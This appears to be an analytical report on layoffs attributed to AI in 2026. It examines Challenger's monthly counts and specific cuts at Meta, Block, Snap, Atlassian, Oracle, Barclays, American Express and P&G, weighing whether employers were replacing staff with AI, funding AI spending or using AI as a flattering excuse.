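About 70% of the AI-attributed cuts announced through November 2026 came between March and July, largely from technology companies. How to interpret the total therefore depends heavily on what those companies meant when they blamed AI. They announced 115,693 cuts in those five months for all reasons combined.

### The largest announcements

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) divides May's cuts by industry, state and reason, but it doesn't name the companies behind the record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI. News reports identify many of them. HCAMag's *AI-driven tech job cuts hit two-year high, leaving HR leaders to adapt* (2026) names Meta, Intuit and Groupon. TechSpot (2026) adds Cisco, and ProPakistani's *Shocking Number People Fired in 2026* (2026) adds PayPal, Cloudflare and Coinbase. Duarte's *List of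 Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), a loosely compiled list that its publisher keeps updating, includes the insurance broker Acrisure. The table gives the larger cuts and two earlier ones at Atlassian and Snap.

| Company | When the cut became public | Positions | Share of staff | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | 11 March | 1,600 | 10% | Frees money for AI and sales |
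| Snap | 15 April | 1,000 | 16% of full-time staff | AI reduces repetitive work |
| Meta | 23 April | 8,000 | 10% | Offsets other investments |
| PayPal | May | 4,800 | 20% | Faster adoption of AI and automation |
| Cisco | By 21 May | 4,000 | Not given | Investment in AI infrastructure |
| Intuit | May | 3,000 | 17% | Streamlining while adopting AI |
| Acrisure | May | 2,250 | 11% | Faster investment in AI |
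| Cloudflare | May | 1,100 | 20% | Adapting to AI agents |
| Coinbase | May | 700 | 14% | Market conditions and AI |

Meta's cut, the six below it and Groupon's 400 jobs total 24,250 positions. If Challenger attributed them all to AI in May, they would make up 63% of that month's AI total, with Meta alone making up 21%. But Challenger may have counted Meta's cut in April, when the plan became public, rather than in May, when the company dismissed people on the 20th. Without Meta, the other companies would make up 42% of May's AI total.

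Financial technology companies announced 5,731 job cuts in May and cited AI for most of them. PayPal and Coinbase together planned about 5,500 cuts. Unless another company in the industry announced a cut as large as PayPal's, Challenger must have counted PayPal's whole plan at once. It would have done so even though the plan covered a fifth of PayPal's worldwide staff and was reportedly to be carried out over two or three years.

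Some of the "announced" cuts had already happened. A reduction at the computer maker Dell made up most of the technology total for March, according to Blumenfeld, and Challenger took the number from Dell's annual filing. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) reports that Dell had already cut its global staff by 10%. If Challenger counted those cuts under AI, as seems likely, Dell accounted for more than 9,000 of March's 15,341 AI-attributed cuts.

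Oracle's cuts are harder to find in Challenger's count. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators, came out in late June and showed that its workforce had shrunk from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. Challenger counted only 15,503 cuts at technology companies in June, so it can't have added all 21,000 that month. It may have recorded some of them in the spring, when reporters estimated that Oracle had dismissed between 10,000 and 30,000 people. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) notes that it is unclear how many of the 21,000 worked in the US.

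Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, often appears in lists of these layoffs, but it announced its cut on 26 February, before AI became the most cited monthly reason for job cuts. It planned to lay off more than 4,000 people. If Challenger counted them in February under AI, Block accounted for at least 85% of that month's 4,680 AI-attributed cuts.

### Four meanings of "because of AI"

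Suppose that a software company dismisses 100 of its 400 testers and gives AI as the reason. It could mean four quite different things.

| Meaning | Situation at the company | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | A tool has been running most of the tests for months | Records of the tool's workload from before the cut, and steady quality afterwards without replacement staff |
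| Managers expect AI to do the work soon | The tool is still on trial | Plans based on forecasts, and dismissals before the tool is in general use |
| Salaries are paying for AI | The company needs money for data centres | AI spending that rises as payroll falls, and cuts in jobs that no AI tool affects |
| AI is a flattering explanation | Sales are weak, or the company hired too many testers in a boom | Poor results, pressure from investors, or a plan for the cut that is older than the AI explanation |

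If AI stopped improving the day after a company announced it would cut 100 testers, the effect would depend on the reason for the cut. If an AI tool already ran the tests, the company would manage without the testers. If managers were relying on a forecast of AI's progress, they would soon have to rehire. If the company needed the salaries to pay for data centres, it might cancel the data centres and keep its staff. If weak sales were the real cause, the halt in AI progress would make no difference to the cut.

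Challenger counts all four kinds of cuts under AI if the employer mentions it, and its totals don't show how many there were of each kind. But Andy Challenger said in the March report that AI was visibly replacing jobs at technology companies, where it can take over coding.

A company can have several of these motives at once. Managers already under pressure to cut costs may find an optimistic forecast about AI easier to believe.

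### Meta

Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, wrote in an April memo that dismissing 8,000 people would make the company more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). She didn't claim in the memo that AI could do their work. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open roles.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was more explicit at a staff meeting on 30 April. He described computing infrastructure and people as the company's "two major cost centers" and said that more investment in one meant less money for the other. Paul, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the layoffs were unrelated to Meta's effort to build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) or to its reorganisation of teams around AI. The Next Web's headline, *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*,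 is a fair summary. "Capex" is capital expenditure, here mostly on data centres.

The company's accounts support part of this explanation. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Meta planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025. Weak sales don't explain the cuts, since first-quarter revenue had risen 33% to $56.3 billion. The company was also moving 7,000 employees into AI roles.

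The savings were small compared with the spending, though. Snap expected to save more than $500 million a year by cutting about 1,000 jobs and 300 vacancies, or roughly $385,000 per position if all the savings came from staff. At that rate, Meta's 8,000 dismissals and 6,000 unfilled roles would save about $5.4 billion a year. Its capital spending was due to rise by at least $53 billion, about ten times as much. Meta made a profit of $26.7 billion in the first quarter alone, so it could have kept the staff and paid for the data centres by accepting a lower profit.

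Zuckerberg's later remarks suggest that expectations about AI mattered too. Marneedi (2026), in *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*, quotes a Reuters account of another staff meeting, held in early July. Zuckerberg said that when executives began planning the restructuring in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about AI coding tools and worried about adapting too slowly. He said progress on agents over the previous four months had not "accelerated in the way that we expected", and the new structure had yet to produce benefits.

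The restructuring was broader than the layoffs. *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in June that the restructuring would affect about 20% of employees, roughly the 8,000 dismissals and 7,000 transfers combined. Meta may therefore have reorganised its teams because it expected better agents but dismissed people to save money, as Zuckerberg had said in April.

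A Reuters investigation makes such a clean separation less convincing. *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026), a newsletter summary of the investigation, says Meta's leaders had decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI before Zuckerberg changed his mind. A plan on that scale only makes sense if managers expected AI to take over a lot of work. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that after a year of telling managers to write code, Meta was asking some engineers in an important AI division by September whether they would like to manage teams again.

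Meta's cut best fits a mixture of AI spending and a forecast that was too optimistic, at least on the company's planned timescale. There is little sign that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. Overhiring may also have contributed. Zuckerberg said "I got this wrong" when Meta dismissed 11,000 people in 2022, and the total has since passed 30,000.

### Block, Snap and Atlassian

Block cut about 40% of its staff, leaving just under 6,000 people, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote in a letter to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" and that other companies would reach the same conclusion.

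As with Meta, current sales don't explain Block's cut. Gross profit had risen by 24% to $2.87 billion in the latest quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Block had also invested heavily in AI and built its own tool, Goose. But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in smaller rounds.

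The size of the cut is a reason to doubt that AI was already doing all the work. Tools usually spread through a company unevenly, so if Block had been removing jobs as AI took them over, it would probably have made a series of cuts, with some departments losing far more people than others. Dismissing 40% of the staff at once looks more like a bet on what the remaining 60% could do with AI. If Block keeps growing for a year or two without refilling the jobs, Dorsey's claim will look much stronger.

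Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, mentioned AI in a memo that was mostly about money. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, chief executive Evan Spiegel (2026) wrote of "pivoting towards profitable growth" and a clearer path to net profit. He added that AI lets teams "reduce repetitive work, increase velocity" and serve customers better. Small groups using AI tools had already made progress on the company's subscription service, its advertising platform and a lighter version of its app.

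The claims about small groups are specific enough to be credible, but they don't establish that 1,000 other jobs had become unnecessary. A more direct explanation for the number is that an activist investor, Irenic Capital Management, had publicly recommended cutting about 1,000 jobs, as The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reported. Snap's share price was down about 31% for the year even after rising on the day of the announcement. Snap was unprofitable and cut the number of jobs the investor had recommended, so it probably would have cut many of them without AI.

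Mike Cannon-Brookes, the co-founder and chief executive of Atlassian, an Australian company that makes project management software, wrote in a memo that it was cutting jobs "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". Atlassian (2026) denies that its approach is "AI replaces people", but concedes that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI has no effect on the skills it needs or the number of roles in some areas.

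More than 900 of the 1,600 jobs Atlassian cut were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). AI coding tools would have the most effect there, though a software company has many of its employees in that area anyway. Only about 640 of the jobs were in North America. If Challenger recorded the announced figure, as it normally does, its count of US job cuts included at least 960 jobs outside North America.

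Five months earlier, in October 2025, Cannon-Brookes said on a podcast that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, because demand for new technology would absorb any gains in their efficiency. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) compares this prediction with the March memo. The prediction could still come true by 2030. Atlassian's share price had more than halved between January and the layoffs, in a sell-off across the software industry. The memo says that the standard for growth and profitability at software companies has risen, which sounds like a response to investors.

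If investors were selling because they expected AI to reduce demand for software like Atlassian's, then AI contributed to the cuts without replacing any employees. This makes it hard to treat AI and financial pressure as competing explanations.

Oracle came closer than Meta or Atlassian to saying that AI had already reduced its need for staff. Its workforce fell by 21,000 in a year, and its annual report links part of that decline to its use of AI across its operations, according to Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*. Oracle also cites other factors, including changes in management and products, poor performance, strategic shifts and acquisitions (Cyprus Mail, 2026). It doesn't break the decline down by factor, so its statement could be true even if AI accounted for only a small fraction of the 21,000.

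### The case for AI washing

The argument that companies are AI washing their layoffs starts from differences between the AI label and executives' more detailed explanations. Zuckerberg told staff that the layoffs were about spending, and Atlassian denied having a policy of replacing people with AI. An investor had proposed Snap's cut before the company attributed it to AI. None of the three companies identified jobs that an AI system had taken over.

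The prospect of a higher share price gives companies a motive to attribute job cuts to AI. Block's shares rose by more than 20% in early trading after its announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Snap's rose by about 8% and Atlassian's by nearly 2%, according to Ekpotu (2026) in *More Tech Layoffs*. These gains fit Andy Challenger's view that naming AI can win over investors.

The share prices may also have risen simply because investors expected lower costs. Block, which cut about 40% of its staff, gained the most, followed by Snap, which cut 16%, and Atlassian, which cut 10%. Block also published strong results on the same day, which could explain part of its gain. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of the savings from the effect of citing AI, especially since Block also made the strongest claim about AI and Atlassian the weakest. A better test would compare many cuts of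 similar size, some blamed on AI and some not.

Surveys of employers add to the suspicion that AI was not ready for the work. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also predicted that companies would quietly reverse half of those layoffs, often by hiring abroad or at lower pay. If a company dismisses an American employee "because of AI" and then hires somebody cheaper overseas for the same job, labour costs explain the layoff better than automation does. But the reversals are a forecast, and companies could also make them without hiring cheaper workers.

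The Strada Institute asked nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters about entry-level jobs in 2025. According to 4 Corner Resources (2026), a staffing firm, 46% said AI had led to more entry-level hiring and 13% said it had led to less. These answers are also hard to reconcile with AI replacing workers on a wide scale, though executives may prefer to give a reassuring answer, and a company can hire more beginners while dismissing experienced staff.

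### Companies that rehired

Rehiring is the most concrete evidence in the debate because it is an action, not just an opinion. The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to reduce costs. Bussewitz (2026) describes this and several similar cases in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* but writes that it is hard to know how common they are.

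The best-known American example is Ford. Its AI tools for quality control had disappointed, and in June 2026 it said it had brought in 350 veteran engineers. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, quotes a Ford vice president, Charles Poon, as saying the company had "mistakenly" thought AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Only some of the engineers were former employees, and Bussewitz reports that Ford "hired or promoted" them, though many accounts say it "rehired" all 350. The number of people who lost a job to AI and got it back must therefore be smaller than 350.

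Estimates of how often this happens vary a lot. Illingworth reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they cut because of AI, presumably counting only managers who had made such a cut. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) says that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This figure is only an upper limit on rehiring because it includes companies that regretted the decision but never rehired anyone.

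One popular survey result almost certainly far overstates how often employers replace workers with AI and then ask them back. SHL, which sells tests for assessing job candidates, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults, about half of them in the United States. Nearly one in five of the Americans said this had happened to them, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). About 160 million Americans have jobs, so one in five would be roughly 30 million people. Employers attributed only about 214,000 announced cuts to AI from 2023 through November 2026. Challenger's count misses many layoffs, but it is hard to believe that it misses more than 99% of those caused by AI. Many respondents must have understood the question more broadly, or the sample must have been unrepresentative.

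Rehiring is also weaker evidence of AI washing than it may seem, because a company that used AI as an excuse to cut surplus staff wouldn't need those people back when the AI disappointed. Klarna and Ford therefore seem to have sincerely overestimated what AI could do, as does Meta, which went back to appointing managers. These cases show that employers sometimes attribute cuts to abilities their AI systems don't have, but they don't show that the employers were lying.

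These reversals don't establish what AI can do now, either. Klarna's chatbot dates from several years ago, and a company that failed to replace its staff with the tools of 2024 or 2025 might succeed with newer ones. Reporters are also less likely to cover a company that cut 50 jobs and never needed to refill them than one that reversed its cuts.

### Replies to the AI washing argument

Meta, Block, Atlassian and Cloudflare were all growing quickly, so they had little bad news to hide. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, dismissed a fifth of its staff while its revenue was rising by more than 30% a year. It said that this was neither a cost-cutting exercise nor a judgement on anybody's performance. In the usual form of AI washing, a struggling company presents a layoff as innovation. That description fits Snap much better than these four. Growing companies may still have hired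 too many people, though, and admitting that is more awkward than announcing an AI strategy.

Job cuts made to pay for AI are also connected to AI, even when no software takes over the work. Meta might have kept many of the 8,000 people it cut if it hadn't been doubling its capital spending. It isn't AI washing to say that they lost their jobs because of AI, though it would be misleading to say that AI replaced them. Much of the confusion here comes from readers who see "AI-attributed" and assume replacement.

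Andy Challenger has pointed out that companies that exaggerate AI's role also take a risk with their employees. Klaric describes low morale at Meta after the cuts and a culture that had "turned mercenary". In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers who had been asked back said they would want a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. The survey is a poor guide to how many workers have been asked back, but the answers suggest why an employer that expects to recruit again might avoid naming AI as the reason for cuts.

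In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts and plans to hire 11,250 people, more hires than any other industry planned. They may have been exchanging one set of skills for another, as Atlassian said it was doing. Some may also have been replacing expensive staff with cheaper ones. Challenger's hiring figures don't show which jobs the companies wanted to fill.

Vagueness is probably a bigger problem than outright deception. Snap is the only one of the four companies examined here whose cuts seem to have had mainly other causes, with AI added as a more flattering reason. Meta and Atlassian were fairly open about wanting to spend the money on other things, and Block made a large bet that could still succeed or fail. None of the four has published evidence that AI was already doing the work when the jobs were cut.

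### Amazon's cuts as a contrast

Technology companies don't always attribute job cuts to AI, even when they could. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, cited advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. Later that week the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts weren't really driven by money or, for now, by AI. He attributed them to culture, saying that fast growth had left the company with too many layers.

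Amazon sells AI services and was spending heavily on data centres, so Jassy had good reasons to blame AI if he thought investors would reward it, but his explanation is closer to an admission of overhiring. It may also have been more tactful towards the employees who remained, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than Galetti's.

Amazon had given two explanations for its cuts, so Challenger had to choose a label. Fortune reported that Challenger attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025. That total could include all of Amazon's 14,000, but it doesn't prove that they were counted there. In January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more cuts. Challenger can't have filed all of those under AI, because its AI total for that month was 7,624. The most likely category is restructuring, which had 20,044 cuts.

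If Challenger had counted January's 16,000 cuts under AI, the AI total through November would have been 158,393, or 23% of all announced cuts instead of 21%. AI would have become the leading reason for the year by the end of April, a month earlier than it did. It would probably also have been first at the end of November, because market conditions exceeded AI's actual total by only about 10,000 cuts, according to the estimate given earlier.

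## Banks and card issuers in October 2026

A year after Amazon's announcement, banks and card companies were making headlines about AI and layoffs. Barclays, a British bank, and American Express, a US card company, announced about 8,500 job cuts between them on 22 and 23 October 2026, and both mentioned AI. Yet Challenger attributed only 1,265 announced US cuts to AI that month, the fewest in any month of the year so far. Most of the job cuts in the headlines were at British banks, and Challenger probably attributed the one large American cut to another reason.

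### The announcements

The table covers the banks and card issuers with job cuts that news outlets linked to AI in October 2026. Three of the figures come from the companies and one from a press report.

| Employer | Source of the figure | Reduction | Period | US share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Company, 22 October | About 5,000 jobs | 2026 | Not given | Not given |
| American Express | Company, 23 October | About 3,500 jobs | Not given | Not given | Probably mostly layoffs |
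| NatWest | Company, 30 October | 1,000 fewer staff | July to September | Not given | Partly the sale of a business |
| HSBC | Press report | 70% of financial advisers and about half of managers and specialists in UK wealth management | Not given | None | Not given |

Barclays told journalists that it had already cut 1,000 jobs and would cut another 4,000 before the end of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026). The 5,000 jobs are about 5% of its workforce. The cuts are worldwide, but the bank expects them to affect its UK business most, Cameron (2026) reported in Newsweek's *AI is coming for bankers*.

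Anna Cross, the finance director, told investors that around 60% of the restructuring actions concerned support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). Cameron describes the 60% as a share of the cuts, which would mean 3,000 jobs. But a restructuring action could also mean closing an office or ending a contract, so the share of jobs may be different. Developers are only one group within support functions, and news reports of the call don't give the number of developer jobs to be cut.

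The chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains", according to Norman (2026), in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*. He also said that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. According to Mawson's account of the call, the cake is a wider overhaul of the bank's data, infrastructure and processes. Perhaps he meant that AI saves money only once the overhaul is done. As recently as May, he had said that AI's "fundamental impact" was coming but that he didn't quite see it "yet".

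The expected savings also suggest that AI is only part of the programme. Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027. If they all came from the 5,000 job cuts, each cut would have to save about £220,000 a year. That is surely far more than the average developer or call-centre worker in Britain costs, so much of the money must come from elsewhere. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI.

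Sharon Graham, who leads the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". The bank was not short of money, since its quarterly profit before tax had risen by 12% to £2.3 billion. But its chief executive called AI the icing, which gave it a smaller role than most headlines did. That suggests the bank was not using AI as an excuse.

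American Express linked its job cuts to AI even less directly. Its chief executive, Stephen Squeri, told investors that the company would eliminate about 5% of its positions and had taken a $336 million restructuring charge. "We needed to become a more agile and efficient organization," he said (Rogers, 2026, *American Express to make job cuts as AI revolution ramps up*). A spokesperson estimated the same day that the company would cut about 3,500 jobs (EconoTimes, 2026, *American Express Spokesperson Estimates About 3,500 Job Cuts*).

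American Express is removing layers of management. Its finance chief argued that the organisation chart had to change before the automation did, according to the summary by Sellers (2026) in *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers*. Canadian HR Reporter (2026) also presented the cuts as preparation in its headline, *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'*. On this account, the managers are leaving to make way for AI, which has not yet taken over their work. The company is also expanding AI across customer service and commerce, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026), but that plan doesn't show how many people the technology can replace.

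Ordinary cost control could explain much of the American Express cut. Costs rose 9% to $14.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *American Express to cut 3,500 jobs as quarterly costs rise* (Ingham, 2026). Revenue also rose 9%, to a record $20.1 billion, and net income rose 28% to $3.7 billion, so the company was cutting jobs while it was doing well financially, as Visa had in July. It had also been adding staff, growing from nearly 77,000 employees at the end of 2025 to about 78,000 when it announced the cut.

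The restructuring charge suggests that American Express will mostly dismiss people rather than rely on attrition. The charge is about $96,000 per job, and companies don't normally pay severance to employees who resign, though some of the money may cover other costs. The company hadn't specified which departments or locations would lose jobs, according to Daily Voice's *American Express To Slash 3,500 Jobs In Sweeping Restructuring* (2026), so the US share of the cuts is unknown.

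Norman writes that NatWest, another British bank, reported that its staff fell by 1,000 in the third quarter and by 1,400 over the year to date. This is not quite the same as announcing job cuts. About a quarter of the reduction came from selling Mentor, a consultancy service whose staff may have kept their jobs under the new owner. The figures also exclude the staff of Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager that NatWest bought. Norman presents the fall as a sign of AI's effect on banking, but a headcount alone can't show why people left.

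The HSBC plan would be the most drastic of the four if it is accurate. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plan, reported in October that the bank would cut its financial advisers in UK wealth management by 70% and roughly halve the division's managers and specialists. Cameron quotes Bloomberg as saying the purpose is to use AI "to serve affluent clients more efficiently". The number of jobs affected can't be calculated without the division's size. Maple pointed out that earlier discussion of automation had focused on routine and entry-level work, whereas advisers and software developers are specialists.

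Coverage in October also mixed new cuts with older plans. Standard Chartered's plan to cut 7,000 jobs runs until 2030 and dates from May, as Mawson reported, although Cameron wrote that the bank had announced it only a month before Barclays. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs, which Mawson also mentions, had warned of slower hiring and a limited reduction in roles, without giving a number. Counting these older plans as new would overstate how much banks announced in October 2026.

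Forecasts made the month look even busier, including a Morgan Stanley warning from late 2025, cited by Cameron, that AI could put more than 200,000 European banking jobs at risk over five years. Employers' own predictions of job cuts from AI have recently been too high. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but a year later, Mawson reports, only 14% said it had. The survey covers businesses in general, not just banks, and 39% of the 2026 respondents expected reductions over the following year.

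### Fewer calls and faster software work

Barclays has published a result from its call centres that shows how technology reduces the number of people a bank needs. Over the past year, better technology for customers reduced call-centre volumes by 10%, according to Cross. Technology inside the centres also made staff more productive.

When a shop's card machine declines a customer's card, the customer might phone the bank. An adviser checks the customer's identity, looks through recent transactions, finds that the fraud system blocked the payment, removes the block and writes a note. Software can shorten this in two places:

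1. The bank's app sends the customer a message asking whether the payment was genuine. The customer taps "yes", the app removes the block, and nobody phones.
2. If the customer phones anyway, an AI tool transcribes the conversation, finds the blocked payment and drafts the note. The adviser checks the draft and takes the next call sooner.

A call centre that receives 1,000 calls a day needs 20 advisers if each handles 50. If volumes fall by 10%, as at Barclays, it needs 18 advisers for the remaining 900 calls. If AI tools then let each adviser handle 54 calls, it needs 17. All the numbers except the 10% are invented.

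The saving could be smaller. Customers use the app for easy problems and phone about hard ones, so the remaining calls take longer on average. If that cancelled out the tools' effect and each adviser still handled 50 calls, the centre would need 18 people instead of 17. Some of the saving is also possible without AI. A button in an app for unblocking a card is ordinary software, and Cross attributed the 10% fall to "technology" in general. Barclays also reduced its employees per branch by around 10% over the same period by changing how it staffs branches.

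Software development differs from answering customer calls because the amount of work isn't fixed. If a bank wants to warn customers before they send more than £1,000 to someone they haven't paid before, a developer has to find the part of the payment system that approves transfers, write the new rule, and test that it doesn't block payments it shouldn't. A colleague then reviews the change and a manager approves its release. An AI coding tool can search the old code and draft both the rule and the tests, leaving the developer to correct them. The bank still needs the review and approval because a mistake could stop thousands of people from paying their rent.

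If the change used to take ten working days, six for searching, writing and testing and four for review and approval, a tool that halved the six would cut the total to seven. A bank could then do the same amount of development with 30% fewer people, or keep everybody and get through more of its backlog, as Atlassian's chief executive had predicted for engineers. Barclays says it is employing fewer developers, a choice that the productivity gain makes possible but that managers still have to make.

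If a bank keeps customer records in five old systems, a developer has to make each change five times, and an AI tool can easily miss one. After the bank merges the systems, the developer makes each change once and the tool is more reliable. But merging the systems would have reduced the work even without AI, so it is hard to say how many of the lost developer jobs AI accounts for. News reports of the call include no figure for developers comparable with the one for call volumes.

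### Why Challenger counted so few

Taborda reported that Challenger recorded 43,994 announced cuts in October 2026, the fewest for that month since 2023. AI accounted for about 3% of them. A year earlier it had accounted for 20%, according to the figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). AI had become a rare explanation for cuts outside finance too. Technology companies announced 5,576 cuts in October 2026, and at least 4,311 of those had a different stated reason, even if every AI-attributed cut in the country was in technology.

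Most of the missing bank jobs were left out because Challenger counts cuts announced by "U.S.-based employers", and Barclays, NatWest and HSBC are based in Britain. Challenger might have included Barclays' US cuts if the bank had published a number for them, but it gave only a worldwide total. HSBC's reported plan covers its UK business, so it would not belong in a US count anyway.

The industry totals support this. Food companies announced the most cuts in October, followed by technology companies and then services, with 5,458, so the Financial category had at most that many. It therefore cannot have included American Express's 3,500 cuts together with Barclays' 5,000, or even with the 4,000 that Barclays had yet to make.

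American Express is harder to explain, because it is based in New York and announced a number. Challenger can't have attributed all 3,500 cuts to AI in October, when the AI total for all employers was 1,265. It could have counted only the US cuts, but those would have to be no more than 36% of the total, and at 36% there would be almost no AI cuts left for other employers. Challenger also normally records the whole announced figure, as it probably did for Visa.

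Another possibility is that Challenger counted American Express's cut a month late, though it had plenty of time to include it in October's total. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) noted that Challenger's AI total for November was more than 16 times October's, and the American Express cut could account for a sixth of the November total if it was added then. But American Express announced the cut on 23 October, and Challenger didn't publish its October count until 5 November. Challenger had also included Visa's cut in its July report, even though Visa only announced it on 28 July.

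The lack of a firm number can't explain why American Express is missing from Challenger's count either, since its spokesperson supplied one on the day of the earnings call. It could keep HSBC out of the count, because Challenger can't calculate job cuts from a percentage of an unknown number of advisers.

Attrition is a weak explanation for October's figures, because Challenger counts announced cuts even when they are made through attrition. According to CME Group, the count leaves out jobs that disappear in small batches over a long period. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reported in July that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed AI. A bank that stops hiring analysts and lets the team shrink by a few people a month may never announce any job cuts. So AI could be reducing employment at American banks while Challenger's AI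 total stays low.

The likeliest remaining explanation is that Challenger listed the American Express cuts under a different reason. Squeri spoke of agility and efficiency, the company described a flatter management structure, and AI was mentioned as something to prepare for. "Restructuring" fits this better than "artificial intelligence". Adams (2026) reported in *Visa says AI is helping to enable workforce cuts* that Visa's management had presented AI-driven efficiency as part of the reason for its cuts. American Express, by contrast, was mostly talking about the future. Challenger could reasonably have put the two companies under different reasons, even though many newspapers gave them much the same headline.

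Challenger's count of job cuts announced by financial technology (FinTech) companies rose from 7,347 through August, in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), to 15,034 through November, according to Blumenfeld. The industry therefore announced 7,687 cuts in three months, more than in the previous eight. American Express's cuts could be among them, but probably aren't. Challenger recorded no FinTech cuts in July and only 225 in August, so it must have put Visa's 2,600 in another category, most likely Financial, and it probably treated American Express the same way.

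FinTech can't have had a large number of AI-attributed cuts in October, whichever industry American Express was counted under. At most 1,265 of FinTech's 7,687 cuts could have been attributed to AI that month, and only if no other industry had any such cuts. The rest came in September or November or had another stated reason. The increase may also come from very few companies, much as PayPal dominated the industry's total in May.

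Companies in the broader financial industry announced 22,912 job cuts through August 2026, down 49% from 44,986 a year earlier. Much of that drop comes from one month, August 2025, when they announced 18,092. Excluding August from both years and adding FinTech, cuts fell about 10%, from 28,707 to 25,748. Blumenfeld doesn't include financial companies among the nine industries with more cuts than the year before, so their cuts were still below the 2025 level in November.

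If Challenger had counted American Express's 3,500 cuts under AI, October's AI total would have been 4,765, slightly higher than September's, and AI's share of the month's cuts would have been 11% instead of 3%. If Barclays had been an American bank and Challenger had also counted its 5,000 cuts under AI, the total would have reached 9,765. That would have been about 20% of a slightly larger monthly count, close to AI's share for the year as a whole. American Express and Barclays would have accounted for almost nine-tenths of the AI total.

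## Procter & Gamble and Allstate in November 2026

AI-attributed cuts rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Two employers outside technology and banking, the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble (P&G) and the insurer Allstate, probably account for most of the increase. Andy Challenger named both as companies tying sizeable cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), a summary of a radio broadcast. Total cuts for all reasons rose by 31,327 in November, and would have risen by 11,600 if AI-attributed cuts had not grown.

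### P&G's plan for 2030

P&G will cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, including contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report. These jobs are in its factories and in the logistics that get its goods to shops. Luc Reynaert, P&G's chief product supply officer, announced the plan at an investor event on 19 November.

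P&G had 52,000 employees in these areas, across 35 countries, according to an earlier stock exchange filing cited in trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The plan would therefore remove 10,400 to 15,600 positions, or more if the 52,000 doesn't include the contractors. The target is global, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026), and news reports of the event give no US share.

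P&G had reasons to cut costs with or without new technology. It wants to save up to $10 billion over four financial years and expects to be saving $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly through these job cuts. *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工* (东方财富网, 2026) attributes the plan to growing price pressure and reports that P&G expects higher commodity costs to add $1.4 billion to its spending this financial year. Weak sales are a less likely motive, since sales excluding acquisitions and currency effects grew by 4% in the three months to September.

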